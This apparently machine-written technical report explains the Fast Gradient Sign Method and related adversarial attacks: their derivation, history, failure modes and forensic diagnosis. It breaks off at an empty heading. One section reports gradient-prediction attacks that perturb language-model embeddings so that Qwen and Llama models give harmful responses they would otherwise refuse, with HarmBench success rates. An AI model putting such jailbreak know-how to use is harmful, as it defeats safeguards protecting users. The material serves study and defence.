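# The Fast Gradient Sign Method and related attacks: how they force wrong classifications and hinder diagnosis

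## Classifiers, input gradients and adversarial examples

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) alters an input to a machine-learning model, usually an image, so that the model gets it wrong. It moves every component of the input up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the model's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as a method that needs less computation than the slow optimisers researchers had relied on. A single step can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one, and attacks that repeat smaller steps can usually force a wrong answer that the attacker chooses.

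The altered image often looks normal to a person, which makes the classifier's decision harder to explain later. The company that ran the system, or a regulator, may have only an ordinary-looking picture and the wrong label. Causing the error and explaining it both depend on a few quantities inside every neural-network classifier.

### From pixels to a decision

A classifier takes an input $x$, which is a list of numbers called components, and assigns it to one of several classes. A 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit is a list of 784 numbers. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph is a list of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A neural network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and adds offsets, and every layer except the last then applies a simple nonlinear function. The weights and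 offsets are the model's parameters, written $\theta$.

The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit $z_k$, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and fox are 4, 2 and 1. Softmax converts them to probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, so the output is "cat" with a confidence of 84%. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding ten to all three changes nothing. They change sharply with those gaps. If the cat logit falls by 1.5 and the dog logit rises by 1.5, the output becomes "dog" with a confidence of 69%. Confidence is high when one logit is well above the others, whether or not that class is correct.

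Training needs a measure of error, and for classifiers the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class $y$:

$$J(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y$$

The loss is zero when the model gives the correct class a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. With the logits above, the loss is 0.17 if the picture shows a cat and 2.17 if it shows a dog.

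### The gradient with respect to the input

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the parameters, which requires knowing the rate at which the loss changes with each one. Backpropagation computes these rates, or derivatives, by applying the chain rule backwards from the output. It starts at the logits, where the derivative of the loss is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class. For the cat picture, these derivatives are −0.16, 0.11 and 0.04. It then works back through the layers, multiplying by the derivative of each and computing the derivative for every parameter along the way. Training moves each parameter a little in the direction opposite to the sign of its derivative, then repeats this with the next examples.

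The calculation need not end at the first layer's parameters. One more multiplication gives the rate at which the loss changes with each component of the input, the parameters being held fixed. This is the input gradient, $\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$. In a classifier with a single layer, $z = Wx + b$, the two gradients are easy to compare:

$$\nabla_W J = (p - e_y)\,x^\top \qquad\qquad \nabla_x J = W^\top (p - e_y)$$

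Here $p$ is the list of probabilities and $e_y$ is a list with a one at the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Both expressions contain the same error term, $p - e_y$. Training multiplies this term by the input to get the gradient for the weights, while an attacker multiplies it by the weights to get the gradient for the input. For the cat picture, the input gradient is 0.11 times the dog weights plus 0.04 times the fox weights minus 0.16 times the cat weights. Brightening the pixels where this sum is positive and darkening those where it is negative raises the loss.

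The formula for the input gradient is longer for a deep network, but computing the gradient takes only one forward pass and one backward pass. Any software that can train the model can compute this gradient.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. If a classifier mislabels a photograph that just happens to be blurred, that is an ordinary error. The perturbation, $\eta$, is the difference between the altered input and the original.

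Two common measures of a perturbation's size can make "slightly" precise. The max norm, $\|\eta\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single component. The Euclidean norm, $\|\eta\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank the same pair of perturbations in opposite orders. Changing all 150,528 components of the colour photograph by 1/255 of their range gives a max norm of 0.004 and a Euclidean norm of about 1.5. Changing only one component, from 0 to 1, gives 1 on both measures.

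FGSM and related attacks normally limit the max norm of the perturbation. The limit, $\epsilon$, is the most that any single input component may change, and all components may change by that amount at once.

An 8-bit image file stores each component as a whole number from 0 to 255. If software rescales these values to lie between 0 and 1, one level becomes 1/255. A limit of 8/255 then allows a change of up to eight levels in either direction, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Values near the ends of the range have less room to change, so a value of 3 can fall only to 0. Saving the image back to 8 bits removes any change of less than half a level.

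Goodfellow and colleagues started from this rounding. If the file format discards differences smaller than one level, a classifier should give the same answer for two images that differ by less than that in every component. For GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, they set $\epsilon$ to 0.007, which is one level on the scale GoogLeNet uses for its inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.007 would be nearly two levels. For handwritten digits they used 0.25, about 64 levels, reasoning that these images are almost pure black and white and that people can still read them easily after the change. A value of $\epsilon$ therefore means little without the scale and the kind of image it applies to.

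Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong class, for instance by raising the loss for the correct one. A targeted attack seeks a particular wrong class, for instance by lowering the loss computed as if that class were correct. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) call these attacks "error-generic" and "error-specific", respectively, and use "targeted" only for attacks aimed at particular users or samples.

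An attacker has gradient access if they can compute the model's input gradient, which requires the model's architecture and parameters but not its training data. Attackers without gradient access can build an adversarial example on their own surrogate model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it succeeds against a model it was not built on.

### How researchers found the phenomenon

The weakness is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early cases to a 1988 paper and to 2004 work on spam filters. Those filters were linear, with a fixed weight for each word. Biggio and Roli describe how a spammer could disguise the words that counted most heavily against a message, or add words typical of legitimate mail, while keeping the message readable.

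Some researchers expected nonlinear classifiers to resist attacks better. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. They suspected that the detector's complicated transformation of the features was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli recall realizing, when they read this, that the attack suited only linear classifiers. An attacker does not need to invert the transformation, because the gradient of a classifier's score gives the direction in which the score changes fastest.

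*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) turned the idea into an algorithm. The classifier gives malicious files a high score $g(x)$ and legitimate files a low one. The attacker starts with a malicious file, repeatedly steps against the gradient of $g$, and pulls the altered file back whenever it exceeds a maximum distance from the original. In the main experiment, the components of $x$ were counts of about 100 keywords in a PDF file. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing objects tends to corrupt the file. Five to ten additions almost always got a file past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin it can find. The attack did nearly as well when the attacker had only a surrogate model trained on 100 files.

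The same paper includes a small demonstration on images, in which a classifier mistakes an altered handwritten 3 for a 7. The attack could change the image by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, enough to turn about twenty pixels from black to white, and the altered digit only weakly resembled a 7. Biggio and Roli later listed this as an attack on nonlinear models, but the classifier was linear.

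Neural networks resisted the plain version of the attack much better, and the input gradient shows why. For a network with one hidden layer and an output $g$ between 0 and 1, Biggio and colleagues derived

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = g(1-g)\sum_{k} w_k\,\delta_k(1-\delta_k)\,v_{ki}$$

where $\delta_k$ is the output of hidden unit $k$, $v_{ki}$ is the weight from component $i$ into that unit, and $w_k$ is the weight from the unit to the output. When the network is very confident, $g$ is close to 0 or 1, the factor $g(1-g)$ is close to zero, and the gradient all but vanishes. The search then stalled after a few steps. This was a weakness of the search more than a strength of the network: once the researchers added a term that drew the file towards typical legitimate ones, the attack made progress again. (FGSM uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, so a tiny gradient still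 yields a full step as long as it is not exactly zero.)

Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered the phenomenon independently, also in 2013, and coined the term "adversarial examples". According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group initially wanted to understand what deep image networks had learned, rather than to study security, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. They expected visible changes to the object or its background, but found changes that people could hardly see.

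Their method solves an optimisation problem, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates compactly. Given an image $x$ and a wrong class $l$, find the image $x'$ that is closest to $x$ in Euclidean distance, that the classifier assigns to $l$, and whose pixels all stay between 0 and 1. The condition on the class is hard to impose directly, so Szegedy's group replaced it with a penalty and minimised

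$$c\,\|x - x'\|_2^2 + J(\theta, x', l)$$

The first term keeps the new image near the old one, the second pushes it towards class $l$, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between them. A line search finds the value of $c$ that gives the closest adversarial example, running the optimiser again for each value tried. The optimiser is box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose routine that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients; the "box" is the permitted range of pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that this method finds adversarial examples reliably, but it needed too much computation to produce them in bulk during training, whereas FGSM needs only a single gradient.

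Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change that produces an error, while Biggio's looked for the most confident error within a fixed limit on the change. Biggio and Roli argue persuasively that the second is the better test of security, because an attacker who may change an image by a given amount has no reason to stop at a change that barely works. FGSM follows the second formulation and uses the max norm to limit the change.

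### Investigating a decision afterwards

Post hoc analysis is the attempt, after a decision, to establish why the system made it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, separate such work from audits before release and from routine monitoring. The investigator starts from one past event, and the findings may have to survive a challenge in court or before a regulator. What the investigator can obtain is the investigator access, and they distinguish three levels of it:

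- **The model itself**, with its weights, training configuration and training data. The typical investigator here is the model's owner.
- **The logs of its deployment**, together with the configuration in force at the time, but without the weights or the training data. A company that runs another firm's model is usually in this position.
- **Inputs and outputs only.** Outside regulators and incident-response teams often have no more than this unless the model's owner cooperates.

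Real cases are less clear-cut, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge. An investigator may well have the weights but not the training data, and the weights are enough to compute input gradients.

They call these levels white-box, grey-box and black-box access, which can be confusing because security researchers use the same terms for attackers. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, which is more than anyone needs to compute an input gradient. Writers on audits also disagree about what the terms mean. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define white-box access as access to weights, activations and gradients, plus the ability to train the model further. They put training data and deployment details in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency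 to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the training procedure and the source code in white-box access but typically leaves out the data. Definitions of "grey-box" differ even more. Casper and colleagues use it for a partial view of the model's inner workings, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to logs with no view of the model's internals.

An attack can also be white-box when the investigation of it is black-box. For example, an attacker might download the published weights of a model that a company has built into its product, and a regulator might later examine the resulting error from outside. The rest of this report therefore states whether an attacker has gradient access, and whether an investigator has the model, the deployment logs, or only inputs and outputs.

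## How the Fast Gradient Sign Method builds a perturbation

FGSM assumes that the loss changes at the rates given by the input gradient everywhere within the perturbation limit. Under that assumption, an exact formula gives the most damaging perturbation, so the attacker does not have to search for it.

### Deriving the step

Write $g$ for the input gradient $\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$. For a small perturbation $\eta$, the loss is approximately

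$$J(\theta, x+\eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + g\cdot\eta = J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\eta_i$$

The first term does not depend on $\eta$, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every $\eta_i$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The limit applies to each component separately, which means that the attacker can solve for each one separately too. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $\eta_i = \epsilon$. If it is negative, the best choice is $-\epsilon$. Either way the component adds $\epsilon|g_i|$ to the loss. Putting the components together gives

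$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g) \qquad\qquad \text{predicted gain} = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

Goodfellow and colleagues published this formula. They describe the approximation as being around the current value of $\theta$, but $x$ is the quantity that varies.

FGSM moves every component with a non-zero gradient by the full $\epsilon$, however small that gradient is. The permitted perturbations form a box, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that the FGSM perturbation is always at one of its corners.

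A limit on the Euclidean norm leads to a different step. The components then share one budget, and the attacker gains most by spending it where the gradient is large. The best perturbation points along the gradient itself:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2} \qquad\qquad \text{predicted gain} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

*What's in the box?!* (2021) calls this version the Fast Gradient Method (FGM). Suppose an input has three components and the gradient is (3, −0.1, 0.5). With $\epsilon = 0.01$, FGSM produces the perturbation (0.01, −0.01, 0.01), which has a predicted gain of 0.036 and a Euclidean norm of 0.0173. An FGM step of the same Euclidean length is (0.0171, −0.0006, 0.0028). Its predicted gain is higher, at 0.053, but it moves the first component 1.7 times as far as the max-norm limit allows. On a photograph, FGM concentrates the change in the pixels with the largest gradients, while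 FGSM makes small changes across the whole picture.

### The algorithm

In practice the attacker does the following:

1. Run a forward pass on $x$ to get the logits and probabilities.
2. Compute the loss against the true label $y$.
3. Run a backward pass all the way to the input to get $g$.
4. Replace each component of $g$ with its sign: 1, −1 or 0.
5. Multiply the signs by $\epsilon$ and add them to $x$.
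6. Clip the result to the valid range, which for pixels is usually 0 to 1.

An attacker who doesn't know the true label can use the model's predicted label instead, since the two are the same for any image the model classifies correctly. To target a particular wrong class, the attacker computes the loss for that class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Clipping can only shorten a step, so the perturbation stays within the limit. Clipping matters most for images that are nearly pure black and white, where it cancels about half of the steps if the signs are evenly mixed.

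The attack needs one forward pass and one backward pass per image, and $\epsilon$ is the only setting the attacker must choose. *Keep It Real* (2025) gives its usual values as 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes.

### A worked example

Suppose a logistic regression model decides whether a 28 by 28 pixel image shows a 3. It computes a logit, $z = w\cdot x + b$, and turns it into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Each of the 784 weights is either 0.05 or -0.05. For an image of a 3, the logit is 2.0, so the model gives "3" a probability of 0.88.

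The loss is $-\log p$ and its input gradient is $-(1-p)\,w$. Since $1-p$ is 0.12, every component of the gradient has size 0.006 and the opposite sign to its weight. FGSM therefore darkens each pixel that has a positive weight and brightens each pixel that has a negative one. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, and assuming that no pixel hits the ends of its range, each change lowers the logit by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. There are 784 of them, which is why such small changes add up to a large one:

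$$z' = 2.0 - 784 \times 0.005 = 2.0 - 3.92 = -1.92$$

The probability of "3" falls to 0.13, so the model now rejects the image with 87% confidence. A limit just above 0.051, or about 13 of the 255 grey levels, would have been enough to change the answer.

The straight-line approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.1 × 784 × 0.006, or 0.47. The loss actually rises from 0.13 to 2.06, about four times as much. Even so, no other perturbation within the limit would raise the loss more. The loss depends on the image only through $z$, which is exactly linear in the pixels, and it rises as $z$ falls, so lowering $z$ as far as possible also raises the loss as far as possible. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for logistic regression for this reason. FGSM isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation for a deep network.

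### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on models typical of their time, mostly using MNIST, a standard set of 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digits. The models included a softmax classifier with no hidden layers, deep maxout networks, in which each hidden unit output the largest of several linear functions of its input, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which scored each class separately by how close the image lay to a central example.

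| Model | Images | $\epsilon$ | Error on altered images | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% on errors |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% on wrong labels |

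On unaltered images, the logistic regression model misclassified 1.6% of the 3s and 7s, and maxout networks of this kind misclassified about 1% of the digits. The value of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 applies after preprocessing that gave the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not comparable with 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The confidence column matters as much as the error column, because an operator might try to catch mistakes by sending low-confidence answers to a person. This would have caught few of the maxout network's errors but nearly all of the RBF network's, because the RBF network's average confidence was 60.6% on clean images and 1.2% on the altered images it got wrong. But RBF networks generalise poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper versions, the ones that resisted the attack fit their training data poorly.

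The best-known example from the paper is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers added the sign pattern multiplied by 0.007, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two images look the same to a person. The sign pattern on its own looks like coloured noise, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with only 8.2% confidence, so the "gibbon" label did not come from the pattern resembling a gibbon. This is a single example, and the paper gives no error rate for ImageNet.

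These figures come from old models, and a limit of 0.25 is large even for black-and-white digits. Researchers no longer rely on one signed step to measure a current model's robustness. According to *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the usual standard is AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, some with gradient access and some without.

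### Where the step fails

FGSM works only if the gradient has the right signs and the loss keeps rising along the step. If either condition fails, a model may look robust when it is not. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) stresses that a model's builders can cause gradient masking unintentionally.

The input gradient most commonly becomes zero when the model is very confident. The error term $p - e_y$ shrinks as the model becomes more certain, but this doesn't affect FGSM until the computer rounds the term to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found this problem in networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one filled-in mark, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the wrong class should have been about $3\times10^{-43}$,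 but the computed value was exactly zero, and so was the whole input gradient. A similar mark with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 gave the wrong class a probability of $1.3\times10^{-16}$, which was large enough to produce a usable gradient.

Mahmood and colleagues attacked images of 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles with PGD, which repeats small signed steps. On a 20-layer network, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 images, while on a linear model it was never zero. The network had no defence; its gradients were zero because it had learned an easy task very well. When the gradient is zero, a one-step attack returns the image unchanged.

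A gradient can also be nonzero but too small to trust. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, examined a network whose units a proposed defence had pushed close to 0 or 1. Many components of its gradient were zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network, which suggested that they were rounding errors. FGSM turns such errors into full-sized steps in arbitrary directions. Brendel and Bethge made the units slightly less steep in a copy of the network, computed the gradient on that copy, and used the resulting image to attack the original.

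Changing the loss is a more general remedy. Yu and colleagues attribute much of the numerical error to the gap between the two highest logits. One loss function from their group's earlier work divides all the logits by that gap, treated as a constant, before applying softmax. For the first ballot mark, this shrinks the gap from 97.8 to 1 and raises the probability of the wrong class to 0.27. With only two classes, the gradient's signs match those from exact arithmetic. Mahmood and colleagues avoided the problem with a different loss, also computed from logits.

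The effect is large enough to distort tests of ordinary models. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) corrected for vanishing loss in a small CIFAR-10 network, with perturbations limited to 4/255. The correction lowered the network's accuracy under FGSM by 8.71% and under PGD by only 0.87%. Training the network with a penalty on large weights, which keeps logits smaller, reduced these drops to 4.48% and 0.19%.

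Some models have no useful gradient. If a classifier first rounds every pixel to a few levels, its output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, and *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) notes that automatic differentiation cannot supply a gradient for it. The output of a decision tree has the same shape. An attacker can often get around the rounding by keeping it in the forward pass and substituting a smooth function for it in the backward pass. If a classifier instead transforms its input randomly, the gradient changes from one run to the next. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) warns that an attack that samples the randomness only once will misjudge the true gradient.

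Curvature defeats FGSM in another way: the gradient is correct at $x$ but misleading a short distance away. Along the direction of the step, suppose the loss changes by

$$\Delta J(s) = a s - \tfrac{1}{2} h s^2$$

where $s$ is the distance moved, $a$ is the slope at the start and $h$ measures how sharply the curve bends down. The loss peaks at $s = a/h$, and beyond $2a/h$ it is lower than at the start. With $a = 1$ and $h = 50$, a step of 0.02 reaches the peak, while a step of 0.05 makes the model's answer slightly better. FGSM always takes the full step, so it jumps over the peak.

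This happens in real networks, especially those trained on one-step examples. *Make Some Noise* (2022) describes such networks as having peaks in the loss very close to the clean image, which mislead FGSM. *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing* (2020) measured the loss before and after each attack during this kind of training and found that the attack could lower it. A common remedy is to take a random step of size $\alpha$, compute the gradient there, and then take a signed step of size $\epsilon - \alpha$. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), this gave a stronger attack on every model its inventors tested, including models not trained on adversarial examples.

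Rounding can weaken a finished perturbation. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, found that saving the altered images in formats that store whole numbers, such as JPEG, PNG and BMP, removed much of the attacks' effect. FGSM should lose less than attacks that make many fractional changes. If the original is an 8-bit image and $\epsilon$ is 8/255, every step is exactly eight levels and a PNG file preserves it. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, each step is 25.5 levels and rounding alters it by only half a level. JPEG also discards fine detail, so it can weaken the perturbation more.

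Coarser rounding has a much greater effect. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reduced images to a few levels per colour and spread the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. With three levels, the perturbations stopped working and the image model DINOv2 remained accurate on clean images, but with twenty levels the perturbations still worked. Such results may not hold against an attacker who plans for the rounding. According to *Keep It Real*, researchers recommended JPEG compression as a defence until others bypassed it completely with a differentiable version of JPEG.

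Printing and scanning do even more damage. Mahmood and colleagues printed their altered ballots on an office laser printer and scanned them, which badly degraded the perturbations. About 99% still worked against the most vulnerable model, a linear one, but none of the perturbations that people could not see worked against the most resilient models.

### Predicting the gradient instead of computing it

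The backward pass is a large part of FGSM's cost, which matters to anyone who needs adversarial examples in bulk. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, remove it. Their attack runs the model only as far as an intermediate layer, reads the list of numbers $h$ that the layer produces, and estimates the input gradient with a linear formula:

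$$\hat g = A h + b \qquad\qquad x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)$$

To find $A$ and $b$, the researchers compute true gradients for a set of training prompts, then fit the formula by regression. They prove that a linear formula gives the best possible prediction for an idealised, infinitely wide network, but they rely on experiments for real networks.

The experiments used language models rather than image classifiers. A language model converts each token of text, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the attack alters these numbers. It counts as a success if the model gives a harmful response to a prompt that it would otherwise refuse. Here the gradient is that of the logit for a target output, so adding the signed step pushes the model towards that output. The results on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, were as follows:

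| Model | Success rate, true gradient | Success rate, predicted gradient | Successes per second, true | Successes per second, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 6.8% | 0.65 | 4.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | 11.6% | about 1.5 | 8.49 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6% | 15.4% | 1.37 | 7.28 |

On Qwen3-4B, the predicted-gradient attack produced 60.5 perturbations a second instead of 5.1. A smaller share of them worked, but successes per second rose by 532%. The comparison somewhat favours this attack, because Ciosek and colleagues chose $\epsilon$ to maximise its successes per second.

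In a separate test with FGM on Qwen2.5-3B, the predicted and true gradients had the same sign in about 61% of components, compared with 50% for guessing. This can be enough because, under the formula for FGSM's predicted gain, an attack with 61% of steps raising the score and 39% lowering it keeps 22% of the gain from perfect signs, if the gradient components are of similar size. However, sign agreement is a poor guide to success. In the same test, a predictor trained on different prompts matched the true signs less often but succeeded more often, 20.7% of the time compared with 12.6%.

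Results were worse on a second set of prompts, JailbreakBench, where replacing true gradients with predicted ones cut FGSM's success rate from 22% to 4% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 6% to zero on the other two models. These figures are uncertain because each model was tested on only 50 prompts, but they do not support a general claim that predicted gradients preserve most of FGSM's strength.

Fitting the predictor also took between 159 and 260 seconds in the FGM test, so the method saves time overall only after about 1,300 to 2,100 attacks. A new model or a different kind of prompt may require a new predictor, and fitting one requires gradient access. The method therefore suits a laboratory testing its own model on thousands of prompts better than an attacker with a single input to alter. Someone who can only type text into a chatbot cannot use these perturbations directly, because they change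 the embeddings rather than the words.

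## Why a small signed change can reverse a decision

In the 784-pixel example, FGSM lowered the logit by 3.92 because hundreds of tiny changes all pushed it the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues generalised this into the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Suppose a linear model has $n$ weights with an average size of $m$. An FGSM step then changes the output by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

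The max norm of the perturbation is $\epsilon$ however many components there are, while its effect grows in proportion to $n$.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly because engineers choose components that make them easy to train. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, passes positive inputs on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Even sigmoid units, which flatten out near 0 and 1, usually operate in the middle of their range, where the response is nearly a straight line.

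### Aligned changes and random noise

Suppose that each pixel of the 3 moves by 0.1 up or down at random. Each move changes the logit by 0.005, but about half of the moves raise it and half lower it. The average effect is zero, and the standard deviation is

$$0.005 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.14$$

The aligned shift of 3.92 is 28 times the standard deviation of the shift from random noise, and 28 is the square root of 784. To reverse the decision, random noise would have to lower the logit by 2.0, or more than 14 standard deviations. That effectively never happens, even though the noise has the same max norm as the FGSM perturbation.

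The ratio reaches $\sqrt{n}$ only if all the weights have the same magnitude. With normally distributed weights, it is about 20% smaller, or 22 for this image. For a colour photograph with 150,528 components, $\sqrt{n}$ is 388. A network can therefore classify grainy photographs accurately and still misclassify a photograph with a perturbation that looks no worse than grain.

Training on random noise doesn't help much either, for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network on digits with a random change of $\pm\epsilon$ to every pixel, and another with changes drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The two networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

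### The evidence of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues varied $\epsilon$ along the FGSM direction and found that the wrong answers filled continuous ranges. A roughly linear model should behave this way, because once a step is long enough to cross the decision boundary, a slightly longer one crosses it too. Szegedy's group had suggested instead that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered densely through the space of possible images, as rational numbers lie among the reals. If so, an attacker who moved steadily in one direction would pass in and out of wrong answers.

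"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests whether different models make the same mistakes, using adversarial examples built on a maxout network. When a softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an example, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. Random choice among the nine wrong digits would give 11%. The appropriate baseline is probably higher, because models favour some digits. When the maxout network mistook pure noise for a digit, for example, it answered "5" 45.3% of the time and never "8". But uneven guessing alone seems unlikely to produce 84.6% agreement.

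Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that all these models resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. The RBF network agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time, which suggested to them that it too is partly linear. They did not claim that this hypothesis explains every shared mistake.

The RBF network's low confidence on its errors also fits the explanation. A linear score keeps rising as an input moves further in the right direction, even if the input resembles nothing in the training data, whereas an RBF score falls with distance from a stored example. The same contrast appears with random noise images, which contain no digit. If any answer with a probability above 0.5 counts as an error, the maxout network was wrong on 98.35% of noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A softmax classifier was wrong on 59.8% and an RBF network on none.

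Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starts, and the networks shared most of the weakness. When their outputs were averaged, examples built on one network still produced an error rate of 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for examples built on all twelve together. If the weakness had come from each network's own quirks, averaging would have cancelled them out.

### More pixels need not mean more weakness

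In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) accepted that the shift grows with the number of pixels but pointed out that the original logit can grow just as fast. Splitting each pixel of the 784-pixel image into four, each with the old weight, raises the aligned shift from 3.92 to 15.68, but it also raises the starting logit from 2.0 to 8.0, so the attacker is no better off.

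They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and training a linear support vector machine on each version. Both classifiers got 2.7% of clean images wrong. The attack needed a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones to make 99% of the digits misclassified. That is a typical change per pixel of 0.16 in the small images and 0.155 in the large ones, so having fifty times as many pixels barely altered the change needed in each.

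A second test produced a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. Every image had a noisy left half, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker who follows its gradient turns the right half of a black image grey and then white, so the image then actually belongs to the other class.

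I think the objection defeats the strong claim that linearity and many dimensions are enough to explain the reversal, but the comparison with noise still holds. High dimension explains why an aligned perturbation has a much larger effect than noise of the same size, but not why ordinary images lie so close to the boundary.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the fact that real images vary in only some of the ways that pixel values could. In many directions, the training images hardly differ from one another. A classifier can put large weights on those directions with almost no effect on how it classifies real images, but an attacker can move an image along them.

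Geometrically, the data form a thin slab and the decision boundary is a sheet that cuts across it. The sheet can tilt until it lies almost flat along the slab. Nearly every image stays on the same side, but the sheet is now very close to all of them. For normally distributed data with variance $v$ along the slab and $v_z$ across it, tilting the boundary from angle $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes the classification of this fraction of the images:

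$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\tan\theta_2\right) - \arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

With $v = 1$ and $v_z = 10^{-6}$, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the answers, so a test on clean images would barely reveal the tilt. But for an image one unit from the boundary along the slab, the shortest distance to the boundary falls from 0.99 units (the cosine of 9°) to 0.16, so an attacker would need less than a sixth of the original perturbation.

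Tanay and Griffin measure how far a decision boundary tilts from that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Some tilt improves accuracy, and any further tilt is overfitting. In their experiments with linear support vector machines, a heavy penalty on large weights brought the boundary close to the nearest-centroid one, while a very light penalty let it tilt along directions of low variance, which produced strong adversarial examples.

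The mathematics covers only linear classifiers. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) conjecture that the decision boundaries of deep networks tilt in the same way and that adversarial training removes the tilt. This would explain their observation that adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lie closer to the region occupied by real images.

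### Networks with random weights

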